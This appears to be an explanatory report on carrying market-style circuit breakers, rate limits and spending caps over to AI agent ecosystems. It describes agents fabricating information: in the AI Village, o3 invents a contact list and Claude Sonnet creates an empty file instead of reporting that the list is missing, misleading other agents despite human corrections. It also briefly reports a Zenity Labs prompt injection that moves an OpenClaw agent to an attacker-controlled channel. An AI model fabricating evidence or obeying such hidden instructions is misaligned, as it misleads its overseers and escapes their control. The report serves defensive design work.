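# Applying market-style damping to AI agent platforms and protocols

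## What makes damping work in markets, and what do AI agent ecosystems lack?

A damping mechanism is a rule that slows, caps or stops automated activity so that a disturbance shrinks instead of growing. For example, stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall in prices, and internet operators temporarily ignore a network route that keeps appearing and disappearing. Researchers now propose similar rules for AI agents, borrowing the term "circuit breaker" from the exchanges. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions such as sending messages, running code and paying for things. Agents that belong to different companies have begun to deal with one another, and one agent's error can become another agent's instruction before a person can step in. The market versions of these rules depend on arrangements that people outside finance rarely notice and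 that agents mostly lack.

### Feedback cascades and the crash of 6 May 2010

A feedback cascade is a run of reactions in which each one causes the next. Suppose that a share falls by 1%, and that programs which sell into falling prices push it down by another 0.5%. If each further fall is half the size of the one before, the total settles at 2%. If each is instead 1.2 times as large, the falls run 1%, 1.2%, 1.44%, and keep growing until sellers run out or something outside the loop stops them. Damping means getting the ratio of each fall to the previous one below one. US share prices went through a growing cascade on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in the Flash Crash. It temporarily wiped roughly $1 trillion off the value of US shares, and Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) name algorithmic trading as a contributor in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Gradient Institute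 for Australia's AI Safety Institute. Trading programs read the same prices and responded within fractions of a second, so one program's sales helped trigger sales by others. Most of the loss reversed the same afternoon, which suggests that the selling itself drove prices down more than any news about the companies did.

### The two US trading halts

After the crash the exchanges wrote a rule for single stocks, limit up-limit down. They filed it in April 2011 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, and the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) gives the swings of 6 May 2010 as the kind of event they had in mind. The SEC approved the rule as a pilot in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. Under the LULD Plan, trading in a stock goes through these steps:

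1. Two securities information processors, the companies that merge price reports from all the exchanges into one feed, compute a reference price for each stock. It is the arithmetic mean of eligible trades over the past five minutes. They replace it after 30 seconds only if the new figure would differ by at least 1%.
2. They set a price band around the reference price and publish it. Exchanges do not execute quotes that lie beyond the band.
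3. If the cheapest offer to sell drops to the lower band, or the highest bid rises to the upper one, the stock enters a limit state. It lasts 15 seconds at most. If traders fill or cancel every quote at the band in that time, trading goes on as before.
4. If they do not, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute trading pause, and all markets stop trading it.
5. The exchange may extend the stop by another five minutes, after which all markets may resume. In the last ten minutes of the day it does not reopen the stock and tries to run its closing procedure instead.

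"Pause" is a misleading word for step 4 of the plan, because a pause is ordinarily a stop that somebody decides on. Here the exchange must act once the 15 seconds have run out, so step 4 is a halt, a stop that a rule imposes automatically when its trigger (a measurement with a threshold) is met.

The width of the band depends on the stock. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) lists a band of 5% either side of the reference price for stocks above $3 in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000 and for the more heavily traded exchange-traded products. The band is 10% for other stocks above $3, 20% for those between $0.75 and $3, and the lesser of 15 cents and 75% for those below $0.75. Most of the bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day. Before then, an S&P 500 stock with a reference price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

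In 2025 the LULD Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 five-minute halts, or about one halt for every nine limit states. The 15-second wait evidently resolves most cases, and the committee saw no need to recalibrate the bands. The counts measure how often the mechanism is triggered, but not how many of the halted stocks would have recovered without a halt.

The market-wide circuit breaker stops everything at once. The New York Stock Exchange introduced the first version in 1988, after the crash of 1987. A notice in the Federal Register (2020) records that all US equity exchanges adopted uniform rules in 2012, for declines steep enough to "exhaust market liquidity", that is, to leave too few willing buyers. The measurement is the fall of the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close, and NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives three thresholds:

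| Level | Fall in the S&P 500 | If it happens before 3:25 p.m. | If it happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 2 | 13% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 3 | 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

According to Cboe's *US Market Wide Circuit Breaker FAQ*, the same information processors watch the index and send the message that starts the halt, and each listing exchange then stops trading in its own stocks. Level 1 can trigger only once a day, so if the market reopens and falls past 7% again, trading continues until the drop reaches 13%. The halt also applies beyond the stock exchanges. Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions* describe procedures that the equity, options and futures exchanges share, and Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*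 (2020), a law firm's briefing, adds over-the-counter trading, the deals that brokers make away from any exchange. Fortune (2020) reported that a Level 1 halt stopped trading for 15 minutes on 9 March 2020, after the index fell 7%.

### Five conditions behind the halts

Both rules depend on measurements that all traders accept. The same processors publish the level of the S&P 500 and the mean price of the last five minutes to everybody, so traders agree on those numbers even when they disagree about what a share is worth.

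Halts also need every order to pass through a single venue or fall under a common plan. US shares have long lacked a single venue, but seventeen exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, are parties to limit up-limit down, a plan they wrote jointly and the SEC approved. This matters for AI agents because it means that scattered activity does not by itself rule out a halt.

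Damping in markets also depends on three conditions that are easier to overlook. Traders reach an exchange through member brokers, whom the exchange has admitted and can identify. The exchange that lists a stock has the power to halt trading in it, and the other markets follow. Everyone also knows beforehand how many minutes a halt will last and how trading will restart, although the halts of 24 August 2015 showed that reopening many stocks at once can cause problems.

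These conditions weaken at night, when few people trade, and several exchanges have recently won approval to trade 23 hours a day. From 6 December 2026, if the planned date holds, stocks will still have price bands between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. Eastern Time, set at 20%, but a stock that hits its band will not halt automatically. The listing exchange may still choose to pause it, and the stock then stays closed until the night session ends. The SEC reasons that more buyers and sellers are likely to be present by then.

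### The agent ecosystem in 2026

Providers, platforms, protocols and principals make up the setting for AI agents. Providers run the models that agents call. Platforms are services where people build or host agents, or where agents meet one another. One company may be both provider and platform. Agent protocols are published specifications for how agents exchange messages, call tools or pay. For example, the Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent is for messages between agents. Each agent acts on behalf of a principal, which is a person or organisation.

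Suppose a traveller asks a personal agent on her laptop to rebook a flight. The agent calls one provider's model and finds a fare-comparison tool through a protocol. It then talks to the airline's customer-service agent, which runs on another provider's model and a third company's platform, and pays through a card network. Most of these pieces already exist. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, can check users in for flights and deal with customer-service systems. The same month, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy for them. No company involved sees the whole transaction.

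Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for a snapshot of mid-2026, and found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. Companies mostly give their staff productivity agents, whose output a person or a test can check, and use narrowly limited agents to answer customers. Links between companies arise anyway, because consumers have started to send their own agents to those customer-service systems. The snapshot rests on conversations with a selection of firms, so it is better evidence about established companies than about hobbyists, who need nobody's approval to run an agent.

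Researchers have documented at least one small cascade among general-purpose agents, in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of its agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and, instead of reporting that there was none, created an empty file with its name. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four spent four days searching, more than eight hours each, although humans repeatedly told them that the list did not exist, and they stopped only when a person stepped in. Reid and colleagues describe the case as drift in what the agents believed. It has the structure of a cascade, since one agent's mistake became another's evidence, but it involved only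 four agents under one operator, and the damage was wasted time.

There is less evidence of AI agents causing anything like the 2010 Flash Crash. Reid and colleagues illustrate destabilising dynamics between agents with a hypothetical example, in which consumers' shopping agents all switch to the cheapest insurer or energy retailer, the retailer raises its price in response, and the agents all move to the next one. The real crash they cite is the Flash Crash, which involved no language models. They do have evidence that different models make similar mistakes. When Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agents built on such models might also buy or sell at the same time, but similar test answers don't show that they would. The short public record of agent failures is weak evidence that they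 are rare, because companies have reputational reasons to keep failures private and incident databases mostly collect failures that were already public.

### Testing agents against the five conditions

AI agents have no shared measure that could trigger a halt the way the S&P 500 does in markets. A company can log everything its own agents do and still miss the wider pattern they belong to. Message volume, transaction rates and spending could each serve as a trigger, but nobody publishes figures for any of them across companies, and none is as widely accepted as a price.

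Agent ecosystems also lack a common gate. Agents affect one another through calls to each other's software, through ordinary language, and through files or web pages that one writes and another reads. The small number of commercial model providers is the nearest thing to a gate, since agents on both sides of a deal may well run on the same few models. A provider can slow down requests to its own models, but it cannot see requests to a rival's models or to models run on private machines.

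Identification is even weaker in AI agent ecosystems. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A commercial platform can give identifiers to the agents it hosts but has no incentive to do so for other agents, and no authority can require self-hosted agents to carry them.

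An operator can halt agents within its own system. The AI Village, for example, eventually banned o3 for repeatedly spreading invented information, and it did not have to consult anyone. But Reid and colleagues write that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads through shared registries, identity services or marketplaces. They add that no standards body has brought the operators together, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a wider halt and interrupted other people's business.

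Reopening after a halt may be the hardest condition to reproduce. When a stock is halted, traders can withdraw their unfilled orders. A halted agent may leave a task half done, with the hotel booked but not the flight, or with goods already on their way to a buyer. Once an agent has committed its principal to another company, the principal cannot undo the deal alone. Sub-agents can also keep running after the agent that launched them shuts down. Anyone restarting the system needs to know what state each part was in, and those records are spread across several companies' logs.

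### Two proposals for carrying the mechanism over

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most explicit transfer of market-style damping to AI agents. It starts from the idea that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, before any single model has it. It proposes governing such a network as a market, with circuit breakers as one of many defences. Automated monitoring would track signs of systemic risk, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or the rate at which agents create new tools. Responses would range from raising transaction costs or imposing rate limits on particular fast-moving agents or parts of the market to halting all non-essential agent activity. After a halt, full operation would resume once someone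 had analysed and classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

On paper, this meets most of the five conditions, largely because Tomašev and colleagues build them into the setting. Their market runs in a sandbox separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and every channel in or out is defined and monitored. Before an agent can enter, its owner must bind a cryptographic identifier to a verified legal identity in a central directory. Authorised overseers can interrupt any agent, along with work it has delegated elsewhere in the sandbox, and there is supposed to be a safe procedure for resuming. Measurement is less developed, since the indicators have no thresholds.

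The rest of the proposal depends on the sandbox, which is hard to keep sealed. Agents are useful because they affect the real world, and each channel that lets them do so can also let problems escape the sandbox. The paper calls this the leakage problem and says that resolving it would require prototyping and testing several market designs, starting with narrow ones. It also says that its framework is for a future large-scale network, not for today's ecosystem. The proposal is therefore best read as a specification of what someone would have to build before a market-style halt could work.

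Reid and colleagues sort existing deployments into three tiers by the minimum shared governance that binds any two agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent in the system. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and accept its rules, which they may write together or take from a mediator such as a marketplace. In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparties on public infrastructure, and any common standards are voluntary.

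By this scheme the US stock market is a federated system, and a circuit breaker for agents fits most naturally at the same tier, because the operator of a marketplace can count transactions across all participants, admit them by contract and suspend them. Reid and colleagues accordingly suggest that shared environments delay transactions to give people longer to respond, and that operators watch for agents acting in step and respond with rate limits or a halt. Exchanges publish their bands in real time, but Reid and colleagues want the triggers hidden for breakers that protect a shared resource, so that agents cannot game them. Tomašev and colleagues would likewise withhold details of the monitoring. A secret threshold is harder to game, but participants cannot plan around it or check that the operator applied it fairly, and it can hardly serve as a measurement that everyone accepts.

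A federated system also has to stay closed, because the marketplace's halts don't apply to an agent that has been persuaded to move to an outside channel. Security researchers at Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an OpenClaw agent open a new chat connection and accept messages there from a bot that the attacker controlled. Something similar happens without an attack when a company builds a customer-service system under singular governance and a customer connects her own agent. The stock market had the same gap in off-exchange trading, and closed it by extending the halts to brokers' private deals.

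For open environments, Reid and colleagues list halts that work across platforms among the unsolved problems. They propose that a company put a circuit breaker on its own agents, with hard limits on how fast they act, how much they consume in total and how often they call tools. A company can adopt these limits without anyone else's agreement, though Reid and colleagues concede that choosing the thresholds is difficult. The limits cap what one company adds to a cascade, but a thousand companies whose agents all stay within their limits can still send the same seller a thousand orders in the same minute.

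## What do provider rate limits slow down, and what do they miss?

A company can choose to put hard limits on its own agents, but agents that run on a commercial model also face the provider's rate limits. These cap the number of requests or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per unit of time. Rate limits work well against cascades in which programs overload a shared server. They do much less to stop agents from passing on each other's mistakes or all placing the same order.

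### How a token bucket works

The usual way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket, the method named in *Rate limits*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude customers. The "tokens" here are permits, not word fragments. The bucket holds at most b permits and refills at a steady r per second until it is full. Each request uses one permit, and the server refuses requests when the bucket is empty.

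A bucket that holds up to b permits and gains r per second admits at most b + rt requests in t seconds, because a customer can use only the permits there at the start and those that arrive. With r = 10 and b = 100, that is at most 100 + 10 × 60 = 700 requests in a minute. A customer who uses up the initial permits and keeps the bucket empty is then limited to 10 requests a second.

The spare capacity b is there for ordinary bursts, but it also lets the start of a cascade through. Suppose a fault makes a group of agents send one request in the first second, two in the next, then four, doubling every second. The bucket above allows every request in the first seven seconds, including the 64 in the seventh. In the eighth second the agents send 128, and the server refuses at least 100 of them. From then on the limit holds the flow to 10 requests a second, but that flow continues until somebody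 fixes the fault, whereas a trading halt would have stopped it.

Providers can make b small to catch bursts sooner. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second.

### What the main providers publish

Providers apply rate limits at the application programming interface (API) through which customers' software reaches their models. Anthropic sets the limits for each organisation, meaning the customer's whole account. Under OpenAI's *Rate limits*, they apply to organisations and to the projects within them. Google limits each project that uses its Gemini models, so creating extra access keys inside one project doesn't raise a customer's limit.

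| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider counts | Requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute | Requests and tokens, per minute and per day | Requests and input tokens per minute, requests per day |
| Whose use it adds up | Organisation, by class of model | Organisation and project, by model | Project, by model |
| What raises the limits | Usage history and account standing | Total payments | Total spending, plus a wait of 3 or 30 days |
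| What the client gets on refusal | Error 429, with the limit exceeded and usually the seconds to wait | Error 429, sometimes with the seconds to wait | Error 429, "resource exhausted" |

Error 429 is the web's standard code for "too many requests". Anthropic and OpenAI also include the customer's remaining allowance in ordinary responses, so a client can slow down before it reaches the limit.

The allowances are large. Anthropic's Start tier, the lowest of its three standard tiers, allows an organisation up to 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute on Claude Opus 5.5. The Scale tier allows up to 13,000 requests, 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens a minute.

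Anthropic's input limit also doesn't count tokens that the model reads from a cache, a stored copy of text the customer has sent before. If 80% of the input comes from the cache, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows 10 million in total. This weakens the limit as a damper on agents, because an agent typically resends its whole history at each step, and most of that history can come from the cache. An agent stuck in a loop may therefore send much more input before the limit slows it, although the limits on requests and output still apply.

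Anthropic and OpenAI also limit how fast a customer's traffic can grow, which is the closest providers come to a price band. Anthropic's version, called a ramp limit, adds a fixed step to the organisation's highest recent usage of a model per minute and refuses traffic above that sum, even if the organisation is well under its ordinary limits. The ramp limit rises with usage and comes back down after a quieter period. OpenAI returns a "slow_down" error for the same purpose. Its rule of thumb is that customers who have reached 1 million input tokens per minute should grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Traffic could still grow about fivefold in an hour at that pace, but the customer's staff would have some time to notice.

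### What happens after a refusal

Many client programs resend a request after it is refused, and OpenAI's official software libraries do so automatically. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chances of success. Retries do little harm when failures are rare and random, but when a server is failing because it is overloaded, they add to the load.

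The standard remedy is exponential backoff with jitter. Backoff means waiting longer after each failure, for example 1 second, then 2, 4 and 8, up to some maximum. Clients that fail at the same moment would then retry at the same moments, so jitter adds a random amount to each wait. Even when the error states a waiting time, OpenAI tells customers to treat it as a minimum and add a small random delay.

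*ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of software that switches between model providers, describes a retry storm that occurs without jitter. One provider fails, and 100 simultaneous tasks move to a second provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. The second provider refuses most of them, and each refused task retries after exactly two seconds. This produces 3,000 requests a minute, or 200 times the quota, and the paper describes the cycle as self-sustaining. That depends on how the second provider counts requests. OpenAI counts failed requests towards the limit, so a client that keeps retrying can lock itself out. A token bucket that counts only admitted requests would still let 15 through each minute. Jitter prevents the synchronised retries but adds no capacity, so 100 requests at 15 a minute take nearly seven minutes however well the clients space them. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue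 of failures in services that run language models, lists runaway charges for partly finished responses as another result of such storms. Its evidence comes from *ContinuityBench*'s own tests, so it isn't separate confirmation.

Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry failed calls. Suppose an agent's tool calls a booking service, which calls a payment service, which calls a database that has stopped responding. If each of the three callers tries three times, one request from the agent becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests at the database. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* gives the general rule that X tries at each of n layers produce X^n requests. Amazon's guide gives an example with five layers, where one request becomes 243.

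Those are worst cases, in which every attempt fails. If attempts fail independently with probability p, a layer that allows n retries after the first attempt makes 1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ attempts on average. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) applies this to three layers with three retries each, for which the worst case is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. When 30% of attempts fail, the load at the bottom layer rises by a factor of at most 2.85, and when half of them fail, by at most 6.59. Retries therefore add little load until failures become common, and then the extra load causes more failures, which cause more retries.

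An AI agent may add its own retries to those already made by the underlying code. The model receives an error message as text, and it may respond by calling the tool again or looking for another tool that does the same job. Some repeats could do damage beyond extra load, since a payment request that timed out may have gone through. The *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for giving agents access to tools, has clients reuse the same identifier when they repeat an action, so that a delayed retry can't carry it out twice. It also requires them to back off conservatively when a refusal doesn't include a waiting time. However, a server can't force a client to wait. It can only keep refusing requests, which also takes some work.

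Client software is therefore a good place for damping. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable services, suggests a retry budget, such as 60 retries a minute for a whole process, after which the process stops retrying failed requests. Amazon added a token bucket for retries to the Amazon Web Services (AWS) software development kit in 2016. AWS's *Retry behavior* documentation now lists a retry quota, backoff and jitter as part of the default mode. Such a default damps retries for every customer who doesn't change it, without customers having to coordinate.

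*HiveMind* (2026) extends the idea to groups of agents with a program that sits between one operator's agents and the provider. The program reads the remaining allowance from each response and pauses agents when little is left. It also adjusts how many requests run at once, using a method borrowed from TCP, the protocol that manages congestion on the internet. It raises the number by half a request at a time while responses are quick, and halves it when they are slow or an error comes back. One refusal therefore cuts eight simultaneous requests to four, and returning to eight takes eight increases. Agents without a similar program will use whatever capacity HiveMind gives up.

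### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retries can keep a system overloaded after the original problem has gone, which engineers call a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background task cuts its capacity to 600, requests begin to fail, and retries double the load to 1,400. When the task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep failing and clients keep retrying.

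Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports and identified 22 such failures at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade. Where reports gave a duration, it was most often 4 to 10 hours, and one incident at IBM lasted 73.5 hours. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. The sample consists of outages bad enough to need a public explanation, and the researchers had to use judgement where reports were vague. Their figures are therefore better evidence about what keeps severe outages going than about how often ordinary services fail this way.

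Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, reproduced the effect in a simulation. Their server could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Clients gave up after 5 seconds and retried up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5 for half an hour. The server never recovered when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it did when the queue could hold only 35.

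The difference comes from how long each queue takes to clear. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, so the client has given up on each request before the server reaches it, and the server spends its time on answers nobody is waiting for. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, before the client gives up. Turning requests away early can therefore save a server, which is the strongest argument for rate limits as a damping mechanism.

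But limiting traffic to its normal level may not be enough once a service has started to fail. In an example from Google's chapter, a service is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting the load to 9,000 would almost certainly not help, because most of the servers are down or restarting. If only a tenth are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000 before the service can stabilise. The chapter adds that rate limiting often ignores a service's overall health and so may fail to stop a collapse that has already begun. Engineers recovered by throttling, dropping requests or otherwise cutting the load directly in more than 55% of the cases that Huang and colleagues studied.

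Google's worldwide quota enforcement system was a single point of failure in the company's outage of 12 June 2025. According to Google's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), the outage began in new quota-checking code that lacked proper error handling. When Google's systems restarted, they all drew on the same infrastructure at once and overloaded it, because the quota service had no randomised backoff. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that engineers had to throttle the restart and that this second stage took another 2 hours and 40 minutes to resolve.

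### How well rate limits brake a cascade

Provider rate limits work well against overload. They act within milliseconds, they require no judgement about what a customer intends, and customers know most of the limits in advance. The provider's contract with the customer gives it the authority to impose them, so nobody has to settle who may do so. Reopening isn't much of a problem either, because the allowance refills automatically and an agent can usually resume its task seconds later.

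A rate limit also acts before a request goes through. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) simulates a group of agents taking irreversible actions, with an operator who can tolerate a fixed total loss. A circuit breaker halted the whole group once observed losses reached that total. Final losses were 1.03 times the tolerance when losses were observed instantly and 2.2 times when they were observed fifty time steps late.

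Rate limits count usage regardless of its effects. OpenAI and Google give similar reasons for their limits: preventing abuse, sharing access fairly and keeping the service running. Anthropic adds preventing accidental overspending. The tiers presumably protect revenue too, since a customer with no payment history can't run up a large bill. None of these aims requires a provider to measure what agents do to anyone outside its service. If an agent made one model call for each 200-token email, the Start tier's 400,000 output tokens a minute would allow 2,000 emails a minute until the organisation reached its spending cap, whether they were appointment reminders or fraud. The limits also miss slow cascades. The four AI Village agents that spent days searching for a contact list that didn't exist could have done so without coming near a limit of this size.

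*The Irreversibility Budget* uses a simulation to measure how much harm can get past limits that count calls. The attacker splits a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones, each below the cap on a single action. Caps on each agent let the full sum through, which is 3.9 times the tolerated loss. A shared ledger that reserved part of the budget before each action, according to the money at risk, let through $459,000. These results come from one simulation in which losses are easy to price. Many harms that agents could cause, such as a false claim that other agents repeat, have no obvious dollar value to enter in a ledger.

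Setting limits customer by customer leaves the total uncontrolled. In the same simulation, caps on each agent kept ten agents within the tolerance, but a thousand agents exceeded it 48 times over, even though all of them complied. A provider's customers are in a similar position, even if none of them opens extra accounts to get round a limit. The provider's own capacity is one check on the total, and OpenAI returns a separate error, code 503, when a model is overloaded. But that error depends on how busy the servers are, so a cascade that is small for a large provider won't trigger it, even if the cascade ruins the one seller that all the agents are contacting.

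The tiers also work against damping. OpenAI moves customers to a higher tier automatically as they pay more, and Google and Anthropic raise limits with spending or usage history. These measures don't distinguish a business whose agents are running out of control from one that is growing. The effect is probably small over a few hours, since Google makes customers wait 3 days for its second paid tier and 30 for its third, and the ramp limits slow any sudden surge. Over weeks, though, heavier traffic leads to higher limits whether or not it is useful.

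Finally, each provider counts only its own traffic. Software like that tested in *ContinuityBench* moves work to a second provider when the first one fails, and an operator could also use it when the first one refuses requests. The first provider would see its load fall, the second would see a surge from a new customer, and neither could tell that it was one workload. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly finds that throttling and budget controls in general reduce the impact of abuse but remain reactive and specific to one workload. It lists coordinating them across agents, tools and tasks as an open problem.

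Providers can already slow one customer down within seconds. To apply the targeted rate limits that Tomašev and colleagues propose, they would also need a measurement across customers and companies to identify which customer to slow and when.

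## Can spending caps and payment mandates stop a runaway agent?

A spending cap limits an agent's total usage, so it can eventually stop failures that are too slow to trigger a rate limit, such as the AI Village agents' search for the contact list.

Spending caps come in two kinds. A compute cap limits what an agent's model calls cost its owner, and a payment cap limits what the agent may pay others. Either kind of spending can grow without the other. An agent that repeats a failed search all night runs up a model bill without buying anything, and an agent that orders the wrong server can spend $20,000 after a few cents' worth of computation.

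### Caps on the cost of computation

When spending on a model account reaches its limit, a budget control can either refuse further requests or send somebody an alert. Anthropic's cap on an organisation's spending refuses further requests. An alert doesn't slow spending until a person reads it and stops the agents. Suppose a company's agents spend a total of $50 a minute on model calls and pass their budget just after the staff have gone home. If nobody reads the alert for eight hours, the agents spend another $24,000.

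A control that refuses requests can also act late, because it relies on a running total of charges that may lag behind actual use. The overspend is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the lag. At $50 a minute with a one-hour lag, that is $3,000, whether the cap was $100 or $10,000. The delayed circuit breaker in *The Irreversibility Budget* overshot for the same reason. Rate limits reduce the overspend by restricting how fast charges can grow. If they hold spending to $10 a minute, the same lag leads to an overspend of $600. Prepaid credit can be overspent in the same way unless the provider deducts the cost of each request as it happens.

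Unlike limits that a developer writes into each agent, a provider's cap applies to the account's total spending, so creating more agents doesn't raise it. But the agents then compete for the same money. Reid and colleagues describe an organisation that gives a team of agents a pool of API credits, refilled daily. Each agent uses credits whenever that helps its own task, so the pool runs out well before the refill and every task stalls, including those of agents that used very little. They also cite GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models shared a renewable resource such as a fishery or a pasture. With neutral instructions, the models depleted the resource quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. An account-wide cap therefore needs smaller allowances within it, or one faulty agent can stop all the others.

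Like a halt, a compute cap can leave a task half done. An operator could reduce this risk by refusing new tasks once 90% of the budget is used and keeping the rest for agents to finish or cancel the tasks they have started.

### One purchase through the Agent Payments Protocol

For payments to other people, the most detailed public design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The current version is 0.2.

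AP2 relies on mandates, signed records of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and a Payment Mandate covers the money. Each has an open form, which states conditions before anyone chooses a purchase, and a closed form, which authorises one specific purchase. According to *AP2 Mandates* in UCP, a related protocol for the whole shopping process, the Checkout Mandate protects the business and the Payment Mandate protects the funds.

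AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for one purchase. A user wants a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, will pay up to $200, and won't be there when the agent buys them. The purchase needs all four mandates:

| Mandate | Who signs it | What it authorises in the example | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | User | One pair of these shoes from one named merchant, within an hour | Merchant |
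| Open Payment Mandate | User | Up to $200 to that merchant, within an hour | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Agent | The merchant's own signed order, one pair at $199 | Merchant |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Agent | $199 from one card to that merchant | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |

To start a purchase, the agent drafts the two open mandates. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, shows them to the user and signs them once the user approves, perhaps with a fingerprint. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the matching private key.

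The agent then assembles an order, the merchant signs it, and the agent signs the two closed mandates. In the sample data, the agent does this within 20 seconds of the user's approval. The agent sends both Payment Mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks the $199 purchase against the user's conditions and issues a payment token. The agent passes the token and both Checkout Mandates to the merchant, which checks the goods and starts the payment. The merchant's payment processor then checks that the token belongs to this order. If the user is present throughout, open mandates are unnecessary because the user approves the finished order directly.

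Suppose the price rises to $210 before the agent orders. The merchant's check would still succeed, since AP2's standard conditions for a Checkout Mandate cover items and merchants but not the price, so the credential provider has to refuse the payment. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, it must check the closed Payment Mandate against every condition in the open one before it releases any means of payment. If a condition fails, it must return a signed receipt with an error. An amount over the maximum presumably counts as an "invalid mandate", which ends the attempt. If the checking party cannot evaluate a condition, the error is "unresolved constraint", which can bring the user back to approve the purchase in person. Any condition that the software doesn't recognise counts as failed.

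A payment mandate is stronger than an instruction in the agent's prompt. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that an agent reads) and that any agent could be an attacker. Ordinary code must therefore check the mandate's conditions, even where the merchant or wallet also uses a language model. A manipulated agent could still buy the wrong shoes if the conditions allowed them, but it could not pay $2,000 for them if the price limit was lower.

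One remaining gap in the design is double spending, in which an agent uses one open mandate for several orders at the same time. AP2 forbids this and asks developers to enforce the rule with code that the language model can't override. Wallets, networks and payment processors can also reject overlapping purchases, but they aren't required to. If none did, a compromised agent could sign ten orders at $199 and spend $1,990 under a $200 ceiling, because the ceiling applies to each payment separately. A cumulative budget would prevent this only if someone kept a reliable running total.

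AP2 also lets the company that supplies the agent sign for the user after obtaining consent, and the sample mandates carry a key labelled as an agent provider's. When it signs for the user, the limit is only as trustworthy as the company's approval screen.

Spending caps are also vulnerable to simple mistakes about units. AP2's documentation defines the maximum payment in whole cents, so $200 appears as 20000 in the sample purchase. But the example next to the definition is 100.50, and the example of a total budget is 1000.00. Software that confuses dollars with cents would set a limit a hundred times too high or too low.

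The sample agents that AP2 publishes use mock payment companies. They show that the messages work together, but they provide little evidence of how often real wallets and banks would refuse the payments they should refuse.

### Card tokens and x402

Card networks build the spending limit into the payment credential. An ordinary card number works for any amount up to the credit limit, but Visa issues tokens that are each specific to one agent. The user approves the agent's instructions with a passkey, a login credential stored on the user's device. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents 'Intelligent Commerce' Superpowers* reports that users can preset dollar limits, merchant categories or prompts for approval, and that these load directly into VisaNet, the company's processing network. In VentureBeat's *Visa just made it possible for AI to spend your money*, a Visa executive says the company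 ties each token to a specific device and application.

Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework* describes similar tokens with programmable controls on each transaction. Mastercard also gives the retailer data on what the consumer intended, including the basket contents, the transaction limit and how long the permission is valid.

American Express published its own framework, Intent Intelligence, in October 2026. As The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* explains, the customer approves instructions, such as the merchant and maximum budget, that define what the agent's payment credential can do. The card issuer receives these instructions before the agent buys anything. American Express is both issuer and network, so it can apply the limit without persuading a separate bank to read it. The framework had no live integrations at launch, according to ABC Money's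 *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

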